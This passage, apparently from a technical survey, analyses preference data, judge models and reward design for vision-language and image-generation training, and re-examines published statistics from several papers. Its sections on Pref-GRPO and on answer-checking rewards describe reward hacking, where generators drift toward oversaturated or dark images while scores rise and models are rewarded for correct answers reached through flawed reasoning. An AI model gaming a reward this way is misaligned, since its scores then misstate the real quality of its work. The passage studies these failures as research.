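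Taking both answers from the same model mattered about as much as the claim checks. When the researchers replaced the chosen answers with RLHF-V's human-written ones, the share of descriptions that mentioned an object not in the image rose from 10.1 to 25.7 percent, even though the human answers were more accurate. They suspect that the model learned differences in style, which it could detect from the text alone, rather than differences in accuracy.

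After four rounds of training, this share had fallen from 54.5 to 10.5 percent. This is the headline reduction of 80.7 percent, which, as with RLHF-V, covers only objects. When people checked answers to the 146 prompts from the RLHF-V study for any type of hallucination, the rate had fallen from 67.1 to 44.5 percent.

A larger model, OmniLMM, even improved by checking its own claims. Its overall hallucination rate fell from 52.7 to 35.6 percent, below GPT-4V's 45.9. Answering a narrow yes/no question is apparently easier than writing a correct description, so a model can catch some of its own errors. It presumably misses errors caused by misreading the image the same way both times. *MiniCPM-V* (2024) adopted the same procedure for a model small enough to run on a phone.

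### GPT-4V as a judge in 2024

The first large test of such judges was *MLLM-as-a-Judge* by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024). The researchers collected about 17,000 answers to questions from 14 datasets, and six of the researchers annotated the answers to provide a standard for the models' judgments. The models had to score single answers from 1 to 5, choose the better of two answers or declare a tie, and rank several answers without ties. GPT-4V did best on all three tasks. The table compares its results with those expected from unrelated or random judgments.

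| Task | Measure | GPT-4V | Random judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Pearson correlation | 0.490 | 0 |
| Pairs, ties included | Share matching people | 0.636 | 0.33 |
| Pairs, ties left out | Share matching people | 0.773 | 0.50 |
| Ranking four answers | Edit distance (lower is better) | 0.361 | 0.66 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models judge pairs well but diverge from people on scores and rankings. The numbers alone don't support this, because the 0.773 for pairs is a share of correct choices and the 0.490 for scores is a correlation. If the judge's scores and people's scores both followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.49 would mean that they ordered about 66 percent of pairs the same way. That is still below 77 percent, but the pairs leave out ties, which are the hardest cases, and the correlation also covers answers to different questions.

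The ranking measure, edit distance, counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one order into another, then divides by the number of answers. It can give small and large mistakes the same score. With four answers, swapping the two worst gives the same distance, 0.5, as swapping the best with the worst. If each ranking had four answers, every wrong order would score at least 0.5, so GPT-4V's average of 0.361 means that it got at least 28 percent of the orders exactly right, compared with 4 percent for random ordering.

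The consistency tests have a similar problem. The researchers repeated each judgment six times and called it consistent if more than half of the results were identical. GPT-4V met this standard for 67.5 percent of pairs, 61.1 percent of scores and 41.8 percent of rankings. But a judge choosing at random would meet it 30 percent of the time for pairs, which have three options, 8 percent for scores, which have five, and almost never for rankings, which have 24. Allowing for chance, GPT-4V's scores were at least as stable as its comparisons. Gemini's comparisons were far more stable than its scores (54.7 against 5.4 percent), but 5.4 percent is below the 8 percent expected from random scoring, so that figure may be wrong.

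Stronger support for comparisons comes from asking people whether they accepted each judgment, which is the same question for every task. They accepted 79.3 percent of GPT-4V's comparisons, 69.9 percent of its scores and 62.1 percent of its rankings. Chen and colleagues also found that several weaker judges gave almost everything a score of 4, a fault that comparisons avoid.

But high agreement with people doesn't show that a judge used the image, and GPT-4V may not have needed it for many of these pairs. When researchers withheld the image on a sample of 425 pairs, GPT-4V matched people in 86.8 percent of cases without ties, compared with 77.3 percent on the full set with images. The samples differ, and a judge without the image may declare more ties and decide only the easy cases. With ties included, GPT-4V matched people only 49.1 percent of the time without images, and the correlation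 of its scores was also low, at 0.299.

### Checklists and newer judges

*Judge Anything* (Pu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to video and audio, with 1,500 questions and tasks. It reports 66.55 percent agreement with people on pairs and 42.79 percent on scores for tasks where a model answers in text, and 53.37 and 30.05 percent for tasks where a model produces images, video or audio. These figures come from a combined judge that pools the verdicts of all five models, although the abstract calls them averages. Chance levels differ here too, since a random judge would match one of three verdicts 33 percent of the time and one of five scores 20 percent of the time. A score of 4 where people gave a 5 also counts as a complete miss.

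More useful is what happened when the judges got a checklist written for each question. The table covers tasks with text answers.

| Judge | Pairs, ties included | Exact score match | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no checklist | 61.2% | 38.4% | 0.461 |
| GPT-4o, checklist | 60.8% | 42.0% | 0.623 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no checklist | 60.5% | 37.5% | 0.456 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, checklist | 70.6% | 54.6% | 0.745 |

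Checklists helped scoring more than they helped comparisons, probably because a judge given only a scale has to decide what a 3 means, while a judge comparing two answers can use one as a standard for the other. Gemini 1.5 Pro may have gained the most partly because it had drafted the checklist items that people then chose from.

Extra instructions can also make a model agree with people less often. On tasks with generated images, video or audio, GPT-4o's agreement on pairs fell from 52.6 percent without a checklist to 30.3 percent with one, slightly worse than guessing. Pu and colleagues found that it described details that were not in the outputs. When Chen and colleagues made GPT-4V reason in three steps before judging, it hallucinated less but agreed with people less often.

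*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest figures on the 2024 benchmark. On pairs without ties, GPT-4o agreed with people 73.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.9 percent for the best of the researchers' own judges, which has 32 billion parameters, and 66.3 percent for the open model Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking. None of these is a current frontier model, so the results show more about affordable judges than the strongest ones.

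Small differences on this benchmark mean little. The paper lists GPT-4V at 71.7 percent, a figure it takes from an earlier study, while Chen and colleagues measured 77.3 percent. With ties included, the paper's rows for GPT-4V and GPT-4o are identical on all 14 datasets, which must be a copying error.

### Order, length and a model's own answers

A judge with position bias prefers an answer because of where it appears. LLaVA had an extreme form of this bias. It returned the order "ABCD" in 88.2 percent of cases when the ranking prompt contained that sequence as an example.

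Length also biases scores. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 lengthen answers without changing their meaning, and the average score on a five-point scale rose by 0.6 points with GPT-4V as the judge and 0.75 points with Gemini. GPT-4 couldn't see the images, so any visual detail it added was a guess. A gain of that size could easily change which answer is preferred in a pair built from ratings. Li and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4V may have favoured wordy but inaccurate answers in VLFeedback, and Silkie's answers to one hallucination test grew from 22.3 to 27.3 words on average.

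A model trained with DPO can serve as its own reward model, but its reward tends to favour short answers. When Yu and colleagues used this reward to pick the best of 64 answers, the picks were 7.7 words shorter than average. Dividing the reward by the number of tokens in the answer made the picks 3.9 words longer than average.

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, is harder to measure because those outputs may really be better. Chen and colleagues describe GPT-4V's self-preference as slight but give no number. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V gave its own answers an average of 4.70 and those of the next best model 3.95. GPT-4V was much stronger than the other 11 models, so most of the gap is probably deserved, but we can't tell how much from the ratings. RLAIF-V mostly avoids the problem because both answers in a pair come from the same model.

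### When the answer outweighs the image

The bias most specific to vision-language models is accepting what an answer claims about the image. Park and colleagues separate two causes. The judge may misread the image, or it may read the image correctly when asked directly but still score a false answer at least as high as the correct one.

To tell these apart, they needed answers that were wrong only about the image. Suppose a photograph shows six oranges, and the question is how many remain if someone takes two:

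- Correct answer: There are six oranges, so four remain.
- Perception error: There are five oranges, so three remain.
- Perception and reasoning errors: There are five oranges, so two remain.

The answer with only a perception error has correct arithmetic, so the error can't be detected from the text alone. A judge that scores this answer as high as the correct one has made a mistake, and asking the judge how many oranges there are shows whether it misread the image.

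| Judge | Total errors | Judge misread the image | Judge read the image correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 23.5% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B after training | 14.3% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

Each judge could answer the visual question in more than half of the cases it misjudged, so better perception alone would not solve the problem. The untrained judges were more than 80 percent accurate when the false answer contained both perception and reasoning errors, but their accuracy fell by more than 10 points when it contained only a perception error.

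The remedy was to train on such answers. A strong model (GPT-5 is the paper's example) checked that the original answer was correct, listed three to six visual details that the question didn't mention, and wrote the two false versions. The researchers discarded false versions that still reached the right final answer. As in the caption chains of Blume and colleagues, the order is known in advance, but it is less certain here because the model writes the two false answers separately, so the second may not contain the first one's perception error.

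The judge scores all three answers together, and GRPO rewards it for the resulting order. The reward equals the share of the three possible pairs that the judge orders correctly, so the correct order earns 1, an order one neighbouring swap away earns 2/3, an order two swaps away earns 1/3, and the reverse order earns 0. Park and colleagues nevertheless present this as an alternative to pairwise rewards.

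Another experiment used 10,000 training examples per version and tested agreement with people on the 2024 benchmark.

| Training of Flex-Judge-VL-7B | Correlation of scores | Pairs, ties left out | Ranking distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.404 | 0.623 | 0.517 |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 0.454 | 0.641 | 0.515 |
| Perturbed answers, pairwise reward | 0.458 | 0.644 | 0.513 |
| Perturbed answers, ranking reward | 0.476 | 0.648 | 0.500 |

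Ordinary preference pairs produced about 70 percent of the gain in scores and pairs, and switching to perturbed answers added very little. The perturbations may matter more for perception errors, but the table doesn't measure those. The drop from 23.5 to 14.3 percent was measured on test answers made with the same kind of edit as the training answers, so models' own errors may be harder to catch.

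Training on orderings alone improved the judge's correlation with human scores, which is useful when only comparisons are available. But correlation doesn't change if every score is a point too high, so the judge may still need a reference point for its scale. The average correlations in the paper's main table also shouldn't be compared with GPT-4o's. The table lists an average of 0.466 for the trained Flex judge, but its results on the 14 datasets average 0.350, while GPT-4o's average 0.439.

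### What swapping the order can detect

Researchers usually check a judge's comparisons by showing it the same two answers in both orders. If the verdict changes, they can discard the pair or, as Bansal and colleagues did, call it a tie. A change may reflect position bias or randomness, and repeating the comparison in the same order helps distinguish them. Randomizing the order instead requires fewer comparisons, and position bias then adds noise to the labels without favouring any type of answer.

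Swapping the order of the answers can't detect length bias, self-preference or trust in a false description, because these depend on the answer itself rather than its position. A judge that always picks the longer answer gives the same verdict in both orders, so it looks consistent. Collecting more labels doesn't help either, because the errors all go in the same direction and don't average out. To find such a bias, researchers have to change only the suspected cause, as in the tests with lengthened answers and altered visual details, or check the verdicts against labels known to be right.

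Comparing answers may also make these biases worse. Suppose two answers are equally good, but a judge's underlying rating is 0.3 points higher for the longer one. If the judge scores them separately in whole numbers, they will usually tie, and the longer one will score higher only about 30 percent of the time. But the longer one will win every time if the judge has to choose between them. The results from Tripathi and colleagues fit this pattern, since changing an answer's style reversed direct comparisons far more often than it reversed verdicts based on separate scores. Averaging several ratings, as VLFeedback does, makes the scale finer, so a small bias is more likely to decide which answer scores higher.

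That evidence comes from text alone. For images, Chen and colleagues report length bias in scores and position bias in comparisons and rankings, but these results don't show whether the same bias is larger in one format than in another. Results labelled pairwise may not involve a direct choice between answers. In the evaluation by Park and colleagues, the judge sees both answers but scores each one, and a program picks the winner from the scores. Their altered answers would suit a direct test of the formats, in which the same judge scores the correct and false answers separately, scores them together, and then picks one.

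## Visual reasoning: preference pairs and checkable answers

Park and colleagues could discard altered answers that still reached the right result, but right answers that follow from bad reasoning are harder to avoid when a model writes its own solutions. A program can often check the final answer against a reference, but a person usually has to judge the reasoning.

Suppose a bar chart shows that a shop sold 50 umbrellas in March and 30 in February. The question is how many more it sold in March, and a model writes two solutions:

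- Misread chart: The March bar is at 60 and the February bar is at 40, so the difference is 20.
- Arithmetic slip: The March bar is at 50 and the February bar is at 30, so the difference is 30.

The right answer is 20. The table shows what different kinds of feedback would reward.

| Feedback | Misread chart | Arithmetic slip |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 1 | 0 |
| Pairwise choice by a rater who cares about the answer | Chosen | Rejected |
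| Pairwise choice by a rater who cares about reading the chart | Rejected | Chosen |
| Steps a person would mark correct | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

A pairwise comparison could favor either solution, and the label doesn't record why. Step labels show where each solution goes wrong, but they still credit the subtraction in the solution that misreads the chart, because 60 − 40 is 20. *Grounding the Score* (2026) also separates misread values from faulty arithmetic or logic. It argues that reward models for reasoning steps usually score a step as if the visual facts behind it were reliable, so they could easily miss the misread bars.

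Faulty reasoning towards a right answer seems to be common. In *Evaluating MLLMs with Multimodal Multi-image Reasoning Benchmark*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 4,750 questions about sets of images, with their reference answers, and asked it to write three ways of reaching each answer. People had to correct at least one reasoning step for 1,198 of the questions, about 25 percent. They also found that 355 of the reference answers were wrong, which probably explains some of the faulty steps. Checking answers against those 355 would have penalized correct solutions.

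### Right and wrong solutions as pairs

In 2024, the developers of InternVL, a family of open vision-language models, made preference pairs for reasoning by checking answers. Their 8-billion-parameter model was 58.3 percent accurate on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, when it gave only the answer, but 56.8 percent when it reasoned step by step. In *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) attribute the drop to ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to continue correct text. In use, the model continues its own text, including any mistakes, and long reasoning gives it more chances to go wrong.

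About 2.5 million of their pairs come from questions with a definite answer. For each question, the model wrote up to 32 solutions, and a program compared the final answers with the reference. Solutions with the right answer were labelled chosen and those with a wrong or unclear answer rejected, with at most 15 pairs per question. Nobody judged the reasoning, so in the umbrella example the solution that misread the chart would be chosen over the one with the arithmetic slip, and training would favour the misreading.

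The researchers did not use this method for general questions about photographs or documents, because a program might reject a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference. For another 750,000 pairs without a clear reference answer, they used one of the model's responses as the chosen one, then had the model complete the first half of it without the image and used the result as the rejected response. This second method assumes that text written without the image contains more errors.

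That assumption held up reasonably well in a test on hallucination. Wang and colleagues kept the prompts and chosen answers from RLAIF-V, the dataset built by checking claims one at a time, and replaced only the rejected answers. Training on the new pairs lowered the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object from 18.4 percent to 7.6 percent, compared with 7.3 percent for RLAIF-V's own pairs. Making a pair took 57.5 percent as many tokens as the claim checks. But the cut had to be near the middle. When the model rewrote only the last quarter of each response, the rate was 11.6 percent, perhaps because the two responses were then too similar.

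### Relative, absolute and imitation terms

Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO) trains on these pairs with a loss that has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{relative}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{absolute}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}$$

The relative term is the DPO loss. If $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the DPO rewards of the chosen and rejected solutions, with β at 0.1, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{relative}} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

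$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{absolute}} = -\log \sigma(r_c - \delta) - \log \sigma(\delta - r_r)$$

The absolute term treats each solution separately, pushing the chosen one's reward above a threshold δ and the rejected one's below it. The imitation term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen solution.

Suppose δ is 0 and the chosen and rejected solutions have rewards of 1 and −1. The relative loss is 0.13 and the absolute loss is 0.63. If both rewards drop by 2, to −1 and −3, the relative loss stays at 0.13 but the absolute loss rises to 1.36. A reward of −1 means training has made the chosen solution about 22,000 times less likely, which DPO alone would not penalize.

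However, the threshold is a moving average of earlier rewards, so if all rewards fall together, the threshold falls with them. The imitation term doesn't drift this way, because it depends only on how probable the chosen solution is.

Wang and colleagues trained the same model with different combinations of the terms to separate their effects, using questions from M3CoT, a benchmark of multi-step problems. The table shows accuracy in percent when the model gave only an answer and when it reasoned step by step.

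| Terms in the loss | Answer only | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 59.3 | 57.0 |
| Imitation | 65.7 | 68.5 |
| Relative | 75.8 | 72.7 |
| Absolute | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| Relative and absolute | 77.5 | 78.5 |
| Relative and imitation | 76.4 | 78.9 |
| Absolute and imitation | 77.4 | 78.4 |
| All three (MPO) | 77.7 | 79.1 |

With step-by-step reasoning, the absolute term alone scored 5.7 points higher than the relative term alone, and adding the other two terms to it gained only 0.7 points. But the relative term did just as well once the researchers added imitation, which raised its score from 72.7 to 78.9. The 5.7-point gap therefore may not mean that the model learns more from right and wrong marks than from comparisons.

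The main problem with the relative term was probably that it led the model to write unreadable answers, rather than to reason badly. With DPO alone, 16.4 percent of responses were gibberish or repetition without a readable answer, compared with 0.4 percent when the loss included imitation. If those failures occurred on the same test that measured accuracy, about 87 percent of the DPO model's readable answers were correct, although the model may have failed mostly on harder questions.

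Rejected solutions helped, since every version that used them did better than imitation alone. How the loss used them mattered much less. On the full dataset, three versions that included imitation averaged nearly the same over seven tests scored out of 100: 66.9 for MPO, 66.5 with only the relative term added and 66.1 with only the absolute term added. MPO raised step-by-step accuracy on MathVista from 56.8 to 67.0 percent, while imitating the chosen solutions alone raised it to 64.2.

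Both terms in this experiment used the same answer checks, so the results compare two ways of using absolute labels. They don't show whether having people compare the reasoning would have worked better.

### Step labels from sampled continuations

An answer check can also produce labels for individual steps. In *VisualPRM*, many of the same researchers (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores only the whole solution. They used it to pick the best of several solutions from another model, not to train that model.

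To label a step, they had a model finish the solution from that point 16 times and checked the final answers. The estimated value of step i is

$$mc_i = \frac{\text{continuations with the right answer}}{16}$$

and the step counts as correct if its value is above zero. The dataset has about 400,000 solutions with 2 million steps, which means roughly 32 million continuations and no human labels.

This value measures whether the right answer can still be reached, not whether the step is true. After the two misread umbrella bars, most continuations would subtract 40 from 60 and get 20, so the false readings would count as correct. The slip, 50 − 30 = 30, would probably count as incorrect. These labels therefore rank the misread chart above the slip, the opposite of how a person labelling the steps would rank them.

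The rule is also lenient. If one continuation in ten recovers from a false step, the step still has an 81 percent chance of counting as correct. Only about 10 percent of steps in the whole dataset count as incorrect. But a stricter rule, which required a value above 0.25, lowered accuracy at picking solutions from 41.1 to 40.0 percent.

### A step's value or its improvement

Wang and colleagues also tried a relative version, which compares a step's value with the previous step's. A higher value counts as an improvement, a lower one as a setback, and an equal one as no change. This version did clearly worse, even though it seems fairer to a good step late in a solution that is already likely to fail.

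The table shows accuracy over seven reasoning benchmarks when each method picked one of eight solutions from InternVL2.5-8B. The last column shows how well each method distinguished correct steps from incorrect ones on a human-labelled test, where guessing scores 50.

| Method of picking a solution | Accuracy | Score on labelled steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33.0% | 50.0 |
| InternVL2.5-8B as judge | 33.2% | 48.0 |
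| Process reward model, improvement | 37.4% | 55.0 |
| Process reward model, value | 41.1% | 62.0 |

The researchers blame noise in the labels, and a calculation supports this explanation. Suppose the true chance of success is 50 percent both before and after a step. The two estimates, each from 16 continuations, will be equal only 14 percent of the time, so the step counts as an improvement 43 percent of the time and as a setback just as often. Under the value rule, the same step almost always counts as correct.

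In one of the paper's examples, a step consists only of the words "Steps broken down". Three of 16 continuations from before this step are correct, compared with two from after it, so the relative version would count this empty step as a setback. The same example shows that answer checks can fail. The solution correctly finds the date 11/20 in a letter, and nine of 16 continuations from that point are correct, but the final line, "11/20", has a value of zero. Perhaps the program required another date format.

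Despite these flaws, step labels were more useful than a single label for the whole solution. An outcome reward model trained on nearly the same data reached 39.7 percent when picking from eight solutions and did no better with 128. The process reward model rose to 44.0 percent with 128 solutions. Taking the most common answer, which requires no reward model, gave 40.9 percent.

Human labels for steps are affordable but not always reliable. For the labelled test, 13 people judged 26,950 steps in three days, or roughly 690 steps per person per day, at about 50 cents per solution. In one published example, the annotators marked as incorrect even the statement that a range is the maximum minus the minimum. VisualPRM scored 62.0 and GPT-4o scored 60.3, so neither was good at finding the errors that people had marked.

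### The spread of answer checks

MPO's pairs come from solutions that the model wrote before training, so they become less relevant as the model changes. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model write new solutions throughout training instead. As *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) describes it, the model marks off its reasoning and puts its final answer in a box, so that a program can find the answer $\hat{y}$ and compare it with the reference y:

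$$R(\hat{y}, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answers match} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training usually relies on GRPO or a similar method, so the algorithm compares the solutions' rewards and nobody has to choose between them.

RLVR spread through research on vision-language models in 2025 and 2026. *StructReward* (2026) attributes this to the many reasoning tasks whose answers a program can check, and notes that rewards for final answers scale well. Existing datasets contain millions of such answers, and an answer's length or confident wording can affect a judge model's score but not the program's. RLVR had also just succeeded on text, in models such as DeepSeek-R1. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) credits the Vision-R1 model with showing that RLVR also works for images, and lists many successors.

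These papers also report the same main weakness, which is that a reward for the final answer provides little information about the reasoning steps. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) describes models being rewarded for correct answers that their own reasoning doesn't support. In the umbrella example, RLVR, like MPO, would make the misreading more likely.

Some researchers add rewards for the reasoning. *PaLMR* (2026) rewards a model for describing the image accurately as well as for the right answer and format, and *StructReward* adds a reward based on intermediate results. *VRPRM* (2025) trains a process reward model that writes out its reasoning before scoring a step. All three methods still score solutions in absolute terms.

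Choosing better questions can also help. Ye and colleagues recommend questions that a model can learn to answer, but only by using the image. Their larger model, trained on questions of this kind about coordinate plots, also improved on question types it hadn't seen in training. In the umbrella example, asking for the March total instead of the difference would expose the misreading, because the two errors would no longer cancel.

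### Where preferences are still used

Answer checks don't help when a task has no single right answer. *Prioritizing the Best* lists creative writing, open conversation about images and subjective revision of captions among the tasks its method doesn't directly cover. Most recent preference research is about tasks of this kind. In 2026, for example, Blume and colleagues used rankings for video captions, and Zhao and colleagues used comparisons for paintings.

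The division isn't strict, however. Feng and colleagues trained on preference pairs to reduce hallucinations, although a person can check many claims about an image. *Fine-Grained Preference Optimization Improves Spatial Reasoning in VLMs* (2025) applies preference training to spatial questions, many of which have definite answers. These examples show that researchers still use preferences, but not how common they are compared with answer checks.

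Preference pairs could also be used to compare the reasoning itself, which an answer check misses. Reward models may not yet be able to judge reasoning when a question involves several images. Cheng and colleagues made 2,313 pairs by matching GPT-4o's faulty reasoning with human corrections. They tested eight reward models on these pairs in two separate test sets, randomizing the order within each pair. They conclude that current models can hardly rank such pairs and that the models' results are unstable.

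### Comparing reasoning within a group

*AffectOmni* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) trains a model to answer questions about people's emotions and intentions in videos, combining answer checks with a judge that compares reasoning. Such a question can have a reference answer, but a model may guess it from the background instead of looking at the people.

The researchers therefore add two rewards to the answer check. A judge model decides whether the reasoning takes expressions, gestures and interactions into account, and whether it follows events in the right order. Each reward has a weight of 0.2, compared with 1 for the answer check.

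When the judge scored each solution on its own, more than 73 percent of the scores fell between 9 and 10 on a ten-point scale. If all four solutions to a question get a 9, GRPO can't learn from the judge which one reasons best. Researchers in image generation have the same problem. In the new version, the judge sees all four solutions together, compares them, and gives each a score from 1 to 10. The judge is asked to give different scores but doesn't have to pick a winner.

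The table compares the two methods. Variation is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their average.

| Measure | Scored separately | Scored together |
|---|---|---|
| Variation across all scores | 0.153 | 0.325 |
| Variation within a group | 0.049 | 0.138 |
| Average accuracy on IntentBench | 69.78% | 71.89% |

Scoring the solutions together nearly tripled the variation in scores within a group, but more variation doesn't mean better judgments. A judge that scored at random would also spread its scores widely, and asking a judge for different scores can make it rate equally good solutions differently. GRPO often divides rewards by their standard deviation, which already enlarges small gaps, so breaking ties correctly should matter more than spreading the scores.

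The gain in accuracy, from 69.78 to 71.89 percent, is also hard to interpret. The same two figures appear in another of the paper's experiments, for a model with only the reward for attention to people and a model with both added rewards. If these are the same models, they differ in their rewards as well as their scoring method, and either difference could explain the gain.

About 85 percent of that 2.11-point gain seems to come from two more right answers in one small category. IntentBench's average gives equal weight to eight categories, and the category about when something happened seems to have only 14 questions. The accuracies in that category, 57.14 and 71.43 percent, correspond to eight and ten right answers. If every question counted equally, the gain would be about 0.5 points, or 15 more right answers out of 2,689. On another benchmark, Daily-Omni, the model with both rewards scored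 61.90 percent, slightly below the 62.57 percent scored by the model with only the reward for attention to people.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether right answers came with relevant visual evidence. For 100 answers, a program highlighted the people and objects that the model's reasoning mentioned. Annotators who saw neither the reasoning nor the correct answer then judged whether these were relevant to the question. The model was right in 83.3 percent of cases with relevant evidence and 35.3 percent of the others. The annotators judged the evidence irrelevant for 12 of the 67 right answers. The program may have highlighted the wrong thing in some of these cases, but a reward based only on the answer would have been the same for all 67.

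## Image generators trained on win rates instead of scores

In image generation, a judge gets a text prompt, such as "three red umbrellas leaning against a blue door", and rates or compares images made from it. A good image has to fit the prompt, with the right number of umbrellas in the right colour, and look good. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the usual approach as training a pointwise reward model on people's choices between two images for the same prompt.

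Training a generator to earn high scores can lead to reward hacking, as *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) notes. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) show two examples with FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator. When they trained it on scores from a reward model called HPSv2, the images became oversaturated and their quality collapsed at around step 160, while the scores kept rising. With another reward model, UnifiedReward, the images grew unnaturally dark. They attribute the problem to how GRPO handles scores that are close together, and they replace the scores with win rates.

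### Eight images from the same noise

FLUX.1-dev turns random noise into an image over a series of steps. These steps normally add no randomness, so the same prompt and starting noise always produce the same image. GRPO needs different outputs to compare, so Wang and colleagues follow an earlier method, Flow-GRPO, and add a little noise at each step. They generate eight images for each prompt from the same starting noise, which probably makes the images more alike than if each had started from different noise.

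Similar images get similar scores. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, a gap of 0.001 in a group with a standard deviation of 0.001 counts as much as a gap of 0.1 in a group with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the smaller gap is only noise in the reward model, training still treats it as a real difference in quality. Wang and colleagues call this an illusory advantage. HPSv2's scores were closer together than UnifiedReward's, and its images collapsed sooner, which fits this explanation, but the two reward models differ in other ways too.

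In Pref-GRPO, a pairwise reward model compares the images in a group with each other. The reward for image i is its win rate:

$$w_i = \frac{\text{comparisons that image } i \text{ wins}}{G - 1}$$

Here G is the number of images in the group. When G is 8, an image that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 0.71. The rest of GRPO stays the same, including the division by the standard deviation.

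### Why wider spread can't be the whole explanation

Wang and colleagues argue that win rates help partly because they spread across the whole range from 0 to 1. The table shows a test of this on a group of four images whose scores are close together, assuming the comparisons put the images in the same order as the scores.

| Image | Score | Advantage from score | Win rate | Advantage from win rate |
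|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | −1.34 | 0 | −1.34 |
| B | 0.701 | −0.45 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.702 | 0.45 | 2/3 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.703 | 1.34 | 1 | 1.34 |

The advantages are identical, so training would change the generator in the same way. The win rates are over 300 times as spread out as the scores, but dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference.

Win rates can even give trivial differences more weight. Any four images in a clear order get the advantages in the table, whether they are almost indistinguishable or range from excellent to unusable. If the judge picks winners at random, GRPO still scales the resulting win rates to a standard deviation of 1.

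The two rewards differ when the scores are unevenly spaced. If image D scores 0.900 instead of 0.703, the score-based advantages become −0.59, −0.58, −0.57 and 1.73, while the win-rate advantages stay the same. Win rates therefore limit the influence of an unusually high score. This helps if D scored well only because the reward model favors dark images, but it loses information if D really is much better. With eight images, the highest possible advantage is 2.65 using scores and 1.53 using win rates from a full ranking.

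A change in the order of the images matters more than a wider spread of scores, because it changes which images training favours. Suppose image A is dark, and the reward model wrongly adds 0.004 to its score for that reason. Image A rises from last place to first, and win rates computed from the scores also put it first. A judge that looks at the images together might not make this mistake, so more reliable ordering could explain an improvement that wider spread can't.

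### What changed the results

Wang and colleagues tested the generators mainly on UniGenBench, their own benchmark of 600 prompts. Each prompt has one to five specific requirements, and Gemini 2.5 Pro marks each one as met or not. These labels are absolute, so a model trained on comparisons doesn't get the advantage of being tested on comparisons too. In a check of 400 of these labels, Gemini agreed with the majority of five people 83 percent of the time.

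The table also includes GenEval, an older benchmark for objects, colours and positions, and an automatic score for aesthetic quality.

| Reward in training | UniGenBench | GenEval | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 6.31 |
| Win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 6.35 |
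| Win rates from direct comparisons (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 | 70.53 | 6.52 |

Pref-GRPO scored 5.84 points higher on UniGenBench than training on UnifiedReward scores, which the paper's headline figure gives as 5.84 percent. About 60 percent of the gain comes from three of the benchmark's ten categories: writing text in images, logical reasoning and combining several concepts. The gain was smaller on two outside benchmarks, at 3.25 points on GenEval and 1.65 on T2I-CompBench. The researchers made their training prompts with the same procedure used for UniGenBench's prompts, so the smaller gains are probably a better guide to general improvement.

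The fourth row of the table separates the effect of the reward's form from that of the judge. Converting UnifiedReward's scores into win rates keeps the images in the same order and changes only the spacing between their rewards. This added 0.70 points on UniGenBench, or 12 percent of the full gain, and 0.85 points on GenEval, or 26 percent. In the paper's example images, it also clearly reduced the drift towards darkness. Wang and colleagues conclude that relative rewards are the main reason training became more stable. They may be right, since limiting unusually high scores could slow the drift, but most of the benchmark gain came with the new judge.

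Unlike UnifiedReward, the new judge, UnifiedReward-Think, compares two images directly and reasons in writing before giving a verdict. Either change could make its ordering more reliable. The paper doesn't test UnifiedReward-Think on scoring images one at a time, which would show how much the comparison itself adds. It also doesn't report how often each judge orders images the way people do. Better ordering is the most likely explanation for the gain, but the experiments don't show that comparing caused it.

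The evidence that Pref-GRPO reduces reward hacking comes mainly from example images. The four automatic quality scores are a poor test, because the generator trained on HPSv2 beat the original model on all of them even though its images tended to be oversaturated. Human ratings of the images would be more convincing.

Another experiment made Pref-GRPO's judge less reliable by reversing each comparison with a probability of 10 percent. The UniGenBench score fell by only 1.54 points, to 67.92. On average, such errors turn a win rate of 1 into 0.9 and 0 into 0.1, but dividing by the standard deviation restores most of the spread. Random mistakes are therefore fairly harmless, unlike a consistent preference for dark images.

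Scores can still be useful alongside win rates. Adding a reward for CLIP's measure of how well an image matches its prompt raised the UniGenBench score to 70.02 but lowered the aesthetic score from 6.52 to 6.44.

### Two reward models built on the same network

*ReinDriveGen* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared pairwise and pointwise reward models more directly. The paper's system generates driving videos of rare events, such as a car spinning or rolling over. Recorded driving contains few such events, so the generated cars often look distorted. The researchers wanted a reward model that could recognize better-looking ones.

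Nobody had to judge the training pairs, because the researchers could make three versions of the same vehicle in a known order of quality, much like the captions in a degraded chain. The generator normally receives a rough rendering of the scene for every frame, and the vehicles look worse when it receives one only for every second or fourth frame. The researchers also blurred some of the better images and sharpened some of the worse ones, so that the model couldn't just choose the sharper image.

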